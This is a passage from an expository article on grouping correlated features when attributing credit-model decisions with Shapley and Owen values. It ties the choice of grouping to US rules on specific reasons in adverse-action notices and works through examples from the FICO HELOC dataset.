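Changing one group can also change the credit given to features outside it. The earlier example had two late-payment counts and card use, whose values partly overlap. Suppose the model also uses income, which adds 12 points whatever else is known.

| Player | Late-payment counts separate | Late-payment counts grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days late | 9.5 | |
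| 90 or more days late | 14.5 | |
| Late payments as a group | | 22.5 |
| Card use | 11 | 12.5 |
| Income | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Income ranks above card use when the late-payment counts are separate, and below it when they are grouped. The applicant and the model are the same, and the lender has not regrouped income or card use. If the lender reports the top two reasons, they change from 90-day delays and income to late payments and card use.

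When late payments are grouped into one player, they lose 1.5 points of credit and card use gains them. Income keeps its credit because it adds the same amount in every order. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, and their warning therefore also applies to features that nobody regrouped. They add that the formal properties of a score may not hold in comparisons between groupings.

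Jullum and colleagues suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings, since there is no gold standard for choosing one. Comparing them can show whether a conclusion depends on the groups, but an analyst should not combine numbers from different groupings. For example, adding 22.5 for late payments from one column of the table, 11 for card use from the other, and 12 for income gives 45.5 points instead of 47. The same caution applies to comparisons over time. If a lender revises its groups between two applications, the points attributed to a customer's card use may rise by 1.5 although neither the model nor the customer's file has changed.

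### What US law requires of a reason

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give declined applicants specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, obliges the lender to name the principal reasons behind its decision and to be specific about them, as the CFPB explains in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The requirement also covers decisions to close an account, worsen its terms or refuse a higher limit. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

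One purpose of giving credit applicants reasons is to let them correct errors. According to a Senate report quoted in the 1983 federal appeals decision *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.*, the reasons give an applicant "a chance to rectify the mistake" if the lender acted on wrong information. An applicant whose file wrongly shows a 90-day delay would know what to look for after reading "late payments", but "credit history" would be a much weaker clue.

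The official commentary on Regulation B does not set the number of reasons a lender must give, but the CFPB considers more than four "not likely to be helpful". The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. However, it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

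Lenders may choose the reasons in several ways. One accepted method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who reached or barely exceeded the passing score, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. For a scorecard that adds up points, the shortfall of a group *G* is

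$$\text{shortfall}_G=\sum_{j\in G}(\bar s_j-s_j),$$

where *s<sub>j</sub>* is the applicant's score on factor *j* and $\bar s_j$ is the average in the reference group. A neural network has no separate score for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs an attribution method to supply something comparable.

Under the formula, the group's shortfall is zero if the points for late payments fall 12 below the average and those for length of record exceed it by 12. This cancellation matters legally because a lender that ranked only groups would omit late payments, which may have been a principal reason for the denial.

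Some decisions do not depend on a score. If a lender automatically declines anyone with a bankruptcy, it must disclose the bankruptcy itself rather than a group such as "public records", regardless of how the model's score is attributed to its features.

### How the sample reasons group facts

The commentary does not define "factor", so it does not directly settle whether three late-payment counts are one reason or three. But one of its examples supports counting them as one. If a lender declines an application because the applicant's credit history shows delinquent obligations, the CFPB requires the lender to disclose the delinquent obligations. The example does not distinguish them by length of delay.

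The CFPB sample forms similarly don't separate 30-day from 90-day payment delays. The checklist has a single line for delinquent obligations, one letter states that the applicant's history "of making payments on time was not satisfactory", and a sample letter for businesses mentions slow or past-due payments.

The forms do separate late payments from other signs of trouble. The main checklist has separate lines for collection actions or judgments, garnishment, foreclosure or repossession, and bankruptcy. A lender that put all of these in a "payment history" group would merge reasons that the form lists separately. The number of recent inquiries also has its own line. Under another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that uses a credit score to decline someone must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These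 factors do not replace the lender's own reasons for the denial.

Features can also be worth keeping apart because their records come from different sources. The checklist separates poor performance "with us" from delinquency with others. An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender obtained the information, as PYMNTS notes for rent records. If a group mixed the lender's own data with a credit bureau's, the applicant would find it harder to know which file to dispute.

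The forms also give an example of a label that is too broad. If a lender considers references from banks and similar institutions but not from finance companies, its reason should be "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant given the broader reason would look for references that the lender ignores.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB addressed machine learning directly in two circulars, which it has since withdrawn. In the 2022 circular, it stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added in a footnote that explanation methods applied after training only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

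The CFPB made the clearest official statement against broad groups in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) and its press release. Under the circular, lenders may not rely on the sample checklist if its reasons do not specifically and accurately describe the principal reasons for a decision. In the press release, the CFPB added that lenders generally cannot point to a "broad bucket". For example, if a lender reduced a credit line because of what a customer bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

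The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, through a Federal Register notice (2025) on May 12, 2025. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" because it was still reviewing whether to keep the documents, but said it would not enforce or rely on them in the meantime. GAO, Congress's audit office, nevertheless classifies the withdrawal as a final rule in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center's online library also marks the 2022 CFPB circular as withdrawn. The circular's text remains on the bureau's website, so a reader could easily mistake it for current policy.

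The withdrawal did not change the act, Regulation B or the official commentary. The bureau's reasons were general. It wanted to reduce compliance burdens and its own enforcement, and it saw no strong reliance on the guidance. It did not argue that either circular had misread the law on specific reasons. The bureau also noted in the Federal Register that it shares jurisdiction with other federal agencies and the states. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is giving bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS. A lender still has to give specific reasons but can no longer cite the circulars as the bureau's current view of how specific those reasons must be.

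### Between repetition and vagueness

Making reasons more specific can reduce the number of useful ones. Suppose an applicant's scorecard shows shortfalls of 14 points for payments 30 to 59 days late, 12 for payments 60 to 89 days late, 11 for payments 90 or more days late, 10 for card use, 8 for recent inquiries, 7 for income and 6 for existing debts. The lender reports up to four reasons.

| Grouping | First reason | Second reason | Third reason | Fourth reason |
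|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every column separate | 30–59 days late (14) | 60–89 days late (12) | 90+ days late (11) | Card use (10) |
| Late payments joined | Late payments (37) | Card use (10) | Recent inquiries (8) | Income (7) |
| Two broad groups | Credit history (55) | Finances (13) | | |

If every column is listed separately, payment history takes three of the four places. Each reason is true and specific, but the applicant does not learn about inquiries or income. The two broad groups cover all seven features, but the applicant can't tell whether to stop applying for credit, pay down a card or catch up on payments. Grouping only the late-payment columns avoids both problems and mostly matches the sample checklist, though the lender would have to add a line for card use.

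The lender could list all seven columns, because four is not a legal maximum. *Adverse Action Notices*, by the training company Bankers Compliance, mentions institutions that still believe they may disclose no more than four reasons. A longer list would prevent splitting from pushing out other reasons, but the applicant would have to work out that three of the seven describe the same problem.

### How lenders turn features into reasons

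To send a notice, a lender needs a table that assigns a phrase to each model input or group of inputs. There is little public evidence of what these tables look like, and the closest comes from bank researchers who write about the calculation.

Miroshnikov and colleagues cite Regulation B as a motivation for their work on groups. They describe it as requiring an explanation of "any attributes in the model contributing to" the decision, which is broader than the principal reasons it actually requires. They also recommend marginal credit when the purpose is to explain a model, but they do not show how to turn a group into a phrase on a notice.

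That step could undo some of the benefit. A lender would probably describe each of the three pairs of monthly repayment statuses as delinquent obligations, so the same reason could appear three times unless the lender merged the pairs before ranking them. A cluster could also join late payments with card use. No line on the sample checklist covers both, and a phrase broad enough to do so might not be specific.

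Nair and colleagues assign credit for a prediction to single features, and Sudjianto and Burakov assign it to whole blocks of features. These too are proposed methods rather than records of the notices lenders send, so they don't show how often real applicants receive repeated or vague reasons.

Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, banks in the state must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors. An applicant whose notice mentions only late payments could then check each late-payment count, but a list of the data would not show how much each count contributed.

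## Choosing and checking a grouping

A lender needs one grouping for all its customers and should choose it before anyone asks for an explanation. None of the arguments so far is enough to make that choice alone. Invariance requires someone to specify which recordings are equivalent, monotonicity holds for any group, and clustering doesn't take into account what the columns mean. They are more useful in sequence, because each can be used to settle a question that the others leave open.

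### An order for the decisions

1. Name the reader and the question. This decides how fine the groups must be. An auditor looking for the use of age needs to see age alone, while an applicant needs reasons to act on or dispute.
2. List the characteristics that the file describes before calculating any attribution. This decides which groups are possible, and it stops an analyst from searching for a grouping that makes some feature look unimportant.
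3. Within each characteristic, join features that the lender could just as well have recorded in another form. This decides how small a group can be.
4. Add features that change together when one event makes the record worse, because the credit for that event should not depend on which column registers it.
5. Measure the dependence between the resulting groups. Strong dependence points to candidates that the list missed, but it should not merge anything without a reason from the features' meaning.
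6. Split groups whose members often push the prediction in opposite directions or call for different actions. This decides how large a group can be.
7. Report the group Shapley values, with Owen values for the features inside each group.
8. Repeat the calculation with one or two other groupings that a reasonable analyst might have chosen, and disclose any change in the leading reasons.

Steps 3 and 6 can conflict. Step 3 would group the debt ratio with income, but raising income and paying off debts are different actions. In a notice to an applicant, this difference matters more, so the lender should keep the two features separate, even though the credit each gets in the explanation then depends on how the lender stores debts.

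### A model with groups built in

The credit-scoring company FICO released the HELOC data, about 10,000 applications for home-equity lines of credit, for a 2018 competition in explainable machine learning. The 23 features come from credit bureau records, and the outcome is whether the customer fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Many column names contain the word "trade", which means a credit account, according to the feature list in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018).

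Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, used the data description to sort the features into ten groups of one to four, and then built a model around the groups. Each group *k* produces its own risk *r<sub>k</sub>*, between 0 and 1, and the log odds of default are a weighted sum of these risks:

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=b+\sum_k \alpha_k r_k,\qquad r_k=\sigma\Bigl(b_k+\sum_{p\in G_k} f_p(x_p)\Bigr).$$

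Here *f<sub>p</sub>*(*x<sub>p</sub>*) is the number of points for the applicant's value of feature *p*, *α<sub>k</sub>* is the group's weight, and *b* and *b<sub>k</sub>* are constants. Grouping the features did not reduce accuracy. Over ten test samples, the model was right 73.8% of the time on average, compared with 73.6% for a similar model without groups. The AUCs were 0.806 with groups and 0.805 without.

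To explain a decision, Chen, Lin and colleagues take the two groups with the largest *α<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>* and name two factors from each. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, these groups were delinquency and the age of the applicant's accounts. The two factors for account age were an average age of 48 months or less and an average age of 69 months or less, so the second added nothing to the first. Grouping should remove this kind of repetition, but it remained within the group because the model scores average age with overlapping ranges.

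In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the model with ranges that do not overlap and published all the numbers for one applicant, whose predicted risk is 61%. The table gives each group's score *α<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>* and its baseline Shapley value in log odds, which is calculated from the published numbers for a reference customer with zero points on every feature.

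| Group | What its features record | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | Share of accounts never late, months since the last delinquency, worst delinquency in the last year and ever | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| External risk estimate | An outside summary of risk | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Revolving balance | Balance as a share of the limit, number of revolving accounts with a balance | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| Account age | Age of the oldest and newest accounts, average age | 1.18 | 0.34 |
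| Satisfactory accounts | Number of accounts in good standing | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Inquiries | Months since the last inquiry, inquiries in six months with and without the last week | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Utilization | Number of bank cards close to the limit | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Instalment loans | Share of accounts that are instalment loans, share of the loans still owed, number with a balance | 0.48 | 0.35 |
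| Accounts with a balance | Share of accounts with a balance | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Account frequency | Accounts ever 60 or more days late, accounts ever 90 or more days late, total accounts, accounts opened in the last year | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The applicant's delinquency features add 1.97 points, which raises the group's risk from 0.232 to 0.685. Multiplied by the group's weight of 2.545, this increase of 0.453 adds 1.15 to the log odds. The log odds are a sum with one term per group, so summed attributions, group Shapley values and Owen totals all agree for these ten groups.

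The score in the third column includes the risk that a group contributes even with zero points, so it is not an attribution. The number of satisfactory accounts scores 0.97, more than inquiries, although this applicant's value adds only 0.0001 points. This constant part tends to be larger for groups with large weights, which may be why the four most common leading reasons in Bertossi and colleagues' study came from the three groups with the largest weights.

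### Taking the file through the steps

Suppose the reader is a declined applicant who wants to know what to fix. The file describes the applicant's payment record, card borrowing, instalment debt, length of credit history and recent applications for credit. The external risk estimate does not fit this list and should stay a single feature. FICO describes it only as a consolidated version of risk markers, so it probably draws on several of the same characteristics.

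The two counts of inquiries clearly belong in one group, because the same information could be recorded differently. One count leaves out the last seven days, so a lender could replace either count with the number of inquiries in the past week. The rule about ratios needs more care. This applicant has 27 accounts, of which 89% (24) were never late and 11% (3) are instalment loans. If every ratio had to be grouped with the quantities used to calculate it, the payment record and the mix of loans would end up in one group, because both percentages depend on the total number of accounts. The list of characteristics prevents this, which is one reason to write it before applying the rule.

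The next step is to identify which features a single event would change. A new missed payment resets the months since the last delinquency and can lower the share of accounts never late. If it stays unpaid, it can also worsen the maximum delinquency and raise the counts of accounts 60 and 90 days late. These features all belong to the payment record. The grouping is less clear for opening an account, which changes the age of the newest account, the average account age, the total number of accounts and the number opened in the last year. The application usually adds an inquiry too. Grouping all of these features would merge length of history with recent applications, which call for different explanations.

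A dependence check would probably find that the external risk estimate is closely related to several groups. That would justify warning readers that its attribution overlaps with theirs, but merging it into the delinquency group would hide whatever else it measures.

To tell which features in a group call for different actions, a lender needs to know which ones an applicant can change. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) labels the HELOC features for age of the oldest account and average account age as fixed, and the balance and inquiry features as changeable. It also lets the number of accounts ever 60 days late go down. This is doubtful, since paying a debt doesn't erase the fact that it was once late. An applicant can dispute an error in the count or avoid adding to it, but can't pay it down like a card balance. So payment record and card borrowing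 should be in separate groups even if they rise and fall together.

### Where the late accounts belong

The published grouping puts the number of accounts ever 60 days late and the number ever 90 days late under account frequency, along with the total number of accounts. This is defensible because all three features count accounts. But a missed payment can change both late counts, while opening an account changes the total, so the fourth step is a reason to move the late counts to delinquency.

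The two groupings give similar results for the applicant in the table. If the late counts stay where they are, delinquency gets 1.15 and account frequency gets 0.04. If they move, the group Shapley values are 1.17 and 0.02. The only change in rank is that account frequency falls below accounts with a balance (0.03), near the bottom.

Even that small change comes from the choice of reference. The applicant has never had an account 60 days late, yet the model adds 0.15 points for the zero in the 90-day column, while the reference gets no points for that column. If the reference were a customer with the same counts as the applicant, neither column would get credit and the two groupings would give identical results.

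The assignment matters more to someone like the applicant described in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), who has had three accounts at least 60 days late. "Account frequency" would be a misleading name for that problem. Still, moving the late counts to another group could shift only a small amount of attribution in the model of Bertossi and colleagues, at most 0.36 units of log odds, because account frequency has a weight of 0.359 and its risk cannot exceed 1.

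The low weight may result from the grouping, however. The model learned one weight for the whole account frequency group, and the weight for delinquency is about seven times as large. If the late counts had been in the delinquency group during training, they might have had far more influence on the prediction. Regrouping them in the explanation cannot show this, because it doesn't change the trained model. A lender that builds groups into its model therefore needs to test the contested assignment both by regrouping the credits and by retraining the model.

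### One applicant, three groupings

Another defensible way to group the HELOC features is by FICO's own five categories. According to Chen, Lin and colleagues, a FICO score is based 35% on payment history, 30% on amounts owed, 15% on length of credit history, 10% on new credit and 10% on the mix of credit types. In this grouping, amounts owed covers card balances, cards close to the limit, instalment debt and accounts with a balance. Payment history includes the two late counts, and the external risk estimate stays separate. The table ranks the applicant's reasons with no groups, with the ten published groups and with the broad categories, using the same model and reference each time.

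| Grouping | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 single features | External risk estimate (0.99) | Card balance as a share of the limit (0.64) | Worst delinquency in the last year (0.60) | Months since the last inquiry (0.45) |
| Ten published groups | Delinquency (1.15) | External risk estimate (0.99) | Revolving balance (0.69) | Inquiries (0.45) |
| Broad categories | Amounts owed (1.28) | Payment history (1.17) | External risk estimate (0.99) | New credit (0.47) |

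Each grouping has a different top reason. Among single features, delinquency comes third because the group's attribution is split among three features: the worst delinquency in the last year (52%), the share of accounts never late (28%), and the months since the last delinquency (20%). With the broad categories, debt comes first because it combines four of the published groups.

The lender can safely say that late payments, borrowing and the external risk estimate were the three main reasons, because they rank highest in all three groupings. If it says that late payments were the most important, it should add that this depends on keeping card debt and instalment debt separate. The ten groups are probably better for an applicant, because paying down a card and paying off a loan are separate actions. The broad categories are better for a manager who wants to know how much debt matters overall.

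The reference also affects the order. Bertossi and colleagues report that changing only the worst recent delinquency to any other value would not have changed this applicant's classification. Removing all of its 1.00 points would have changed it, by lowering the predicted risk to about 46%, so real customers with clean records must still have some points on this feature. With such a customer as the reference, delinquency would get less than 1.15 and might rank below the external risk estimate. An analyst who checks several groupings should also check a second reference.

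### Published advice on choosing groups

In a February 2021 paper, Jullum and colleagues proposed grouping features by type or by dependence and recommended neither over the other. In a workshop paper later that year, they preferred groups based on knowledge of the features. They described groups based on dependence as lacking practical meaning and "difficult to learn from", although easier to study mathematically because they are not tied to one application. They also suggested leaving a few features ungrouped when someone is particularly interested in them, as with the external risk estimate here. They advised against using the method if neither knowledge nor dependence gives sensible groups, and doubted that any explanation would be useful to someone who knows so little about the data.

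Naudot and colleagues set a stricter condition, that a group should contain features people would naturally interpret or remove together, not just features that software can treat as one player. The three inquiry columns meet this condition. The "Personal Information" group in the car insurance example of Jullum and colleagues probably doesn't, since people wouldn't naturally interpret a driver's gender and distance to work as one fact. Naudot and colleagues also advise checking whether another attribution method would change the leading feature. The HELOC applicant shows that another grouping can change it too.

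Both sets of advice leave the decision to a person. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have a language model make it instead. The features they group are patterns of activity inside a language model, not inputs, and researchers trace them to see how the model arrived at its next word. Sorting the features for one prompt by hand can take one to two hours. In the automated version, a language model describes each feature from examples of text that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into named groups.

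Under the instructions, the language model must merge two groups with the same role if keeping them separate "does not help a reader understand the reasoning differently". Whatever the reader might prefer, it must keep features that represent a concept separate from features that promote the corresponding word, and features that suppress a concept separate from both. It can leave weak or irrelevant features ungrouped.

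Patel and colleagues tested whether a language model could use a group's description to find its one member among ten features, on 15 examples that people had already grouped. The language model succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups, 81% to 83% with automatic groups of comparable size, and 22% with random ones. In a similar test with samples of text, it scored about 82% with both human and automatic groups. These tests show that the descriptions distinguish the groups from one another, but a language model did the judging, so they don't show that a person understands the model being explained better.

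The merging rule is also useful for credit explanations, because listing two reasons separately adds little if both would lead an applicant to do the same thing. The rule against merging a concept with its suppression resembles the advice to split groups whose members have opposite effects.

But the tasks differ in ways that limit the comparison. A column in a credit file is defined before the analysis starts, while the meaning of an internal feature is a guess. The language model also forms new groups for every prompt, after being given the predicted answer. A lender that did this could choose groups to suit each decision, and its explanations for two applicants would not be comparable. A lender also cannot drop features that seem irrelevant, because the credits must add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference.

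### Tests against experts and readers

An analyst could also check a grouping against expert judgement. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) built such a test with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine, using images, text and time series. They found that popular explanation methods produced groups that agreed poorly with expert knowledge.

*T-FIX* (2025), which extends the idea to explanations written in words, sets out the original score. Each feature gets the average expert rating of the groups that contain it, or zero if it is in no group, and the final score is the average over all *d* features. When every feature belongs to exactly one group, the score simplifies to

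$$\text{FIXScore}=\sum_{G}\frac{|G|}{d}\,A(G),$$

where *A*(*G*) is the expert rating of group *G*. Large groups therefore count for more. In the car insurance example, personal information has 13 of the 21 listed features and would determine 62% of the score. A lender using this measure should also look at each group's rating, since a poor two-column group would hardly affect the total.

The benchmark rates whether a group makes sense to an expert. It does not test whether the model uses the group, so a sensible grouping could score highly even if its credits were poorly calculated. The benchmark also includes no credit files. Loan officers or compliance staff would have to rate the groups for those.

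There is little evidence from readers. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) tests explanations that highlight groups of pixels. Participants saw an image with explanations for four possible classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. Three people judged each of 100 examples. Explanations from the paper's method were among the easier ones to tell apart, but the results varied so much that no method was clearly best.

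A lender needs to know how grouped explanations of tabular data compare with single-feature ones. Neither this study nor the earlier one, in which 20 people ranked image explanations, makes that comparison. A useful experiment would give each declined applicant one of the two versions and ask what they would change, which record they would check for errors, and whether their application would have succeeded without the late payments. Until someone runs it, the case for grouping in lending rests on the calculations and what the features mean, not on evidence that applicants understand grouped reasons better.

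### Removing features instead

If several columns describe one characteristic, a lender could keep one column and retrain the model. Nohara and colleagues call this common practice, and give weight, height and body mass index as an example of related features. They object that retraining takes more computing time and may reduce accuracy. Their stroke model had 1,714 features, so choosing which to drop would also have been a large task.

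Removing exact copies is better than grouping them. In the first example with duplicated late-payment columns, deleting the duplicates restores credits of 0.225 for late payment and 0.125 for card use. Grouping gives the same numbers, but the lender would still have to maintain columns that add nothing.

Removing a partial copy changes the prediction. In the example with two late-payment counts, knowing both counts and card use raised the predicted risk by 35 percentage points. If the lender drops the count of shorter delays, and the new model predicts what the old one would have expected from the remaining two features, the increase is 33 points. Of these, 19.5 are attributed to late payment and 13.5 to card use, compared with 22.5 and 12.5 when the two counts are grouped in the original model. The simpler explanation is accurate, but it describes a different model, and some applicants close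 to the cutoff would get a different decision.

The HELOC competition offers some evidence on how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring parts of the credit file. Chen, Lin and colleagues criticise a rival entry whose short rules ignored delinquency, account age and account frequency. It classified 71.1% of applicants correctly, 2.7 percentage points fewer than their own model. Its AUC was far lower, at 0.62 against 0.81, but much of that gap probably arises because the rules output only yes or no and so cannot rank applicants within each class. The rival also used a different kind of model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving features out.

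Removing features can also directly help readers understand an explanation. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) compares two ways of choosing five features before training. The first is based only on how informative the features are, and the second also takes into account how easily people understand them. Participants either rate the resulting explanations one at a time or choose the more understandable of two. This design can test whether clearer features make clearer explanations. It cannot test whether people would understand explanations better with features removed or grouped, because it does not include a larger model with grouped features.

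Whoever trains the model can compare it with a version that has fewer columns. If the smaller model predicts equally well and changes few decisions, it is easier to explain, and nobody has to justify a grouping. Auditors and others who must explain a model as it stands cannot remove columns, so grouping is their only way to report a characteristic as one reason.
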